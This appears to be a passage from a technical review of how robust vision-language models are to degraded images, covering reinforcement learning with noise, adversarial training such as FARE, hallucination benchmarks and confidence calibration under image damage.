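When Fu and colleagues applied standard GRPO to the robust planner, it lost part of its robustness. They recommend teaching robustness before reinforcement learning, and the result is also a reason to repeat the damage tests afterwards. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce robustness. Among the released driving models they tested, the average drop in score under the three unfamiliar kinds of damage fell from 3.39 to 2.18 points after reinforcement learning for Qwen-Drive, but rose from 0.30 to 0.77 for NoRD. Despite its small initial drop, NoRD performed poorly overall,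 scoring only 76.6 on clean images, where the best models score about 91.

Scores on clean images are a poor guide to which model will cope best with degraded ones. In 17 of the 55 pairs of driving models, the model that scored higher on clean images scored lower on images with snow. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding that accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated on a benchmark with 14 kinds of image damage.

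Noise training may also fail to protect against the image changes that harm models most. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models are especially sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, such as altered geometry or resolution. Noise and masking don't move anything in the image, so there is little reason to expect training on them to help. Training on spatial changes is the obvious remedy, but cropping and rotation made NoisyRollout's training diverge.

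Some researchers try to repair the image instead. *Robust-U1* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the damaged image and then answer from both versions. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a model's own image generator as a step in its reasoning, and reports gains on unfamiliar combinations of damage without a loss on clean images. Repair alone is less reliable. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), restoring the visual representation without adapting the rest of the model changed accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, by −0.8 to +0.9 points, depending on the damage.

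### Random noise and worst-case changes

Resisting an attacker is much harder than resisting random noise, because random noise rarely changes the pixels in the direction that hurts a model most. Suppose a simple linear model decides between 12 and 17 by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive total means 12. For one image the total is 0.5, so the model answers 12.

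Now let every pixel value change by 0.01, up or down:

- **Random directions:** the effects mostly cancel. The total changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, so the answer is safe by 50 standard deviations.
- **Worst-case directions:** every change pushes the total the same way. It falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, to −0.5, and the model answers 17.

Both changes are equally large at every pixel, but the second has 100 times the effect. In general, the ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that most affects the output.

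Training on the random version therefore teaches this model very little. With a squared-error loss, noise of this size adds an average penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001, while the worst-case change moves the total by 1. Random changes would have to be about 50 times larger for their typical effect to match the margin of 0.5, and changes that large could hide the evidence. Real networks aren't linear, but the same difference between the effects of random and chosen changes is a large part of why tiny chosen changes can fool them.

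Random noise can still be part of a defence. Randomized smoothing, from 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an input and picks the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee against small changes. It needs the noise every time the model is used, as well as in training.

The standard defence, adversarial training, searches for harmful changes during training and teaches the model to withstand them. FARE, published in 2024, applies this to the CLIP vision encoder. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the one in training, it minimises

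$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert \phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where *x* is the clean image and *x′* any altered version within a size limit ε. The encoder learns to give even the worst permitted version nearly the same features as the original. It needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one in a vision-language model. Sim-CLIP, also from 2024, adversarially tunes the encoder without labels too, while Robust-LLaVA (2025) relies on encoders with large-scale adversarial pre-training, which costs far more computing.

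Tang and colleagues include the FARE model in their comparison, but the results are weak evidence about either approach. On RealWorldQA, FARE lost 1.8 points under full-strength damage, and Robust-R1 lost 4.5. However, FARE scored only 43% on clean images, compared with 68% for Robust-R1, and the two use different base models. Tang and colleagues also call their damage "adversarial" although they chose it at random, so the comparison doesn't test FARE against the kind of damage it was built to resist.

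### Hallucination

HallusionBench and POPE test for hallucination on images without added blur or noise, so they don't measure steadiness.

In NoisyRollout's main comparison, the HallusionBench score rose from 69.8% with GRPO to 72.1%. The gain was positive in all four pairs of runs, at 1.4 to 2.3 points. The way the model answers matters more, though:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench |
|---|---|
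| Untrained, reasoning before answering | 64.6% |
| Untrained, answering yes or no directly | 71.2% |
| GRPO, reasoning, mean of four runs | 69.3% |
| NoisyRollout, reasoning, mean of four runs | 71.2% |

Asking the untrained model to reason first lowers its score by 6.6 points. GRPO recovers most of that loss and adding noise recovers the rest, so on average the trained model only matches the untrained one answering directly. Sampling temperature also complicates the comparison, since GRPO and NoisyRollout both scored 70.9% at a temperature of 1.2.

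Jerge and colleagues found that image noise produced a smaller gain on HallusionBench, from 70.2% to 70.7%, while noise in the hidden states raised the score to 71.3%. On POPE, plain GRPO scored 86.8%, image noise 86.5% and hidden-state noise 87.0%. The significant difference (*p* = 0.007) was between the two kinds of noise, not between image noise and plain GRPO.

Jerge and colleagues say that image noise makes hallucination worse, but their results don't support that. In single runs, the POPE score fell by 0.3 points and the HallusionBench score rose by 0.5. The advantage of hidden-state noise is uncertain too. They ran about 15 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call *p*-values between 0.006 and 0.05 only suggestive. With stronger hidden-state noise, the POPE score was 85.9%, lower than with image noise.

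Parikh and colleagues' denoising method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score from 87.2% to 88.1% on clean images and from 72.9% to 75.1% under the strongest noise. The trained model still scored 13 points lower under that noise than on clean images, on a test where guessing gives a score of about 50%.

### Confidence when the evidence is gone

A model trained on damaged images may learn to guess instead of declining to answer when it can't see enough. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise encourages this, because a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, and declining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead scored −*k*, guessing would score higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right exceeded *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

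DVRP's noise term and entropy penalty add to this pressure. A confident answer that the label is unreadable would also have low entropy, but the reward doesn't favour it over a confident guess.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, had models state their confidence with each answer, then trained them to be less confident when the image was damaged. For each pair of answers, one from the clean image and one from a damaged copy, the added loss is

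$$\max\bigl(0,\ c_{\text{damaged}}-c_{\text{clean}}+m+\alpha s\bigr)$$

where *c* is the stated confidence, *s* the strength of the damage, and *m* and α are constants. The loss disappears only when confidence falls by at least *m* + α*s*. A second loss makes the model more confident in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question.

They measured calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that always claims 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. Their tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight kinds of damage, with these results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

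| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| With the damage loss | 62.3% | 61.2% | 0.299 | 0.314 |
| With both losses | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |

The damage loss reduced the error almost as much on clean images (by 0.024) as on severely damaged ones (by 0.026). The model may therefore have become less confident on all images, without learning to lower its confidence when evidence is missing. Average confidence at each damage strength would show whether this happened. The benefit also depended on the model. For InternVL-3.5-8B, an open model of similar size, the average error was 0.358 with the damage loss alone and 0.359 without it.

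Severe image damage lowered the GRPO model's accuracy by only 1.2 points, so evidently it could still answer most of the questions it had been able to answer, using the text or what was left of the image. Lower confidence isn't justified on those questions, but the training loss pushes the model to lower it anyway. For example, a model that can still read the legs of a right triangle as 5 and 12 through light grain should stay confident that the hypotenuse is 13.

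Training on more heavily damaged images made calibration worse. Cui and colleagues trained separate models, each at a fixed damage strength on a scale from 0 to 1. Those trained at 0.2 and 0.4 had lower calibration error at every test strength than those trained at 0.6 or above.

A model's stated confidence doesn't show whether it would decline to answer. The study of refusals described earlier compared answers with and without the image, but a partly damaged image is harder because the model has to detect whether the relevant detail is still visible. A direct test would pair each question with three versions of its image: the original, a noisy copy in which people can still read the evidence, and a copy with the evidence covered. The model could reply that it can't tell.

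The model should answer questions about the first two sets and decline those about the third, where the needed detail is covered. Reporting results separately for each set would show whether a model always guesses or declines to answer when an image is only slightly grainy. People would need to check the third set, because a model can sometimes infer a covered detail from the rest of the image.
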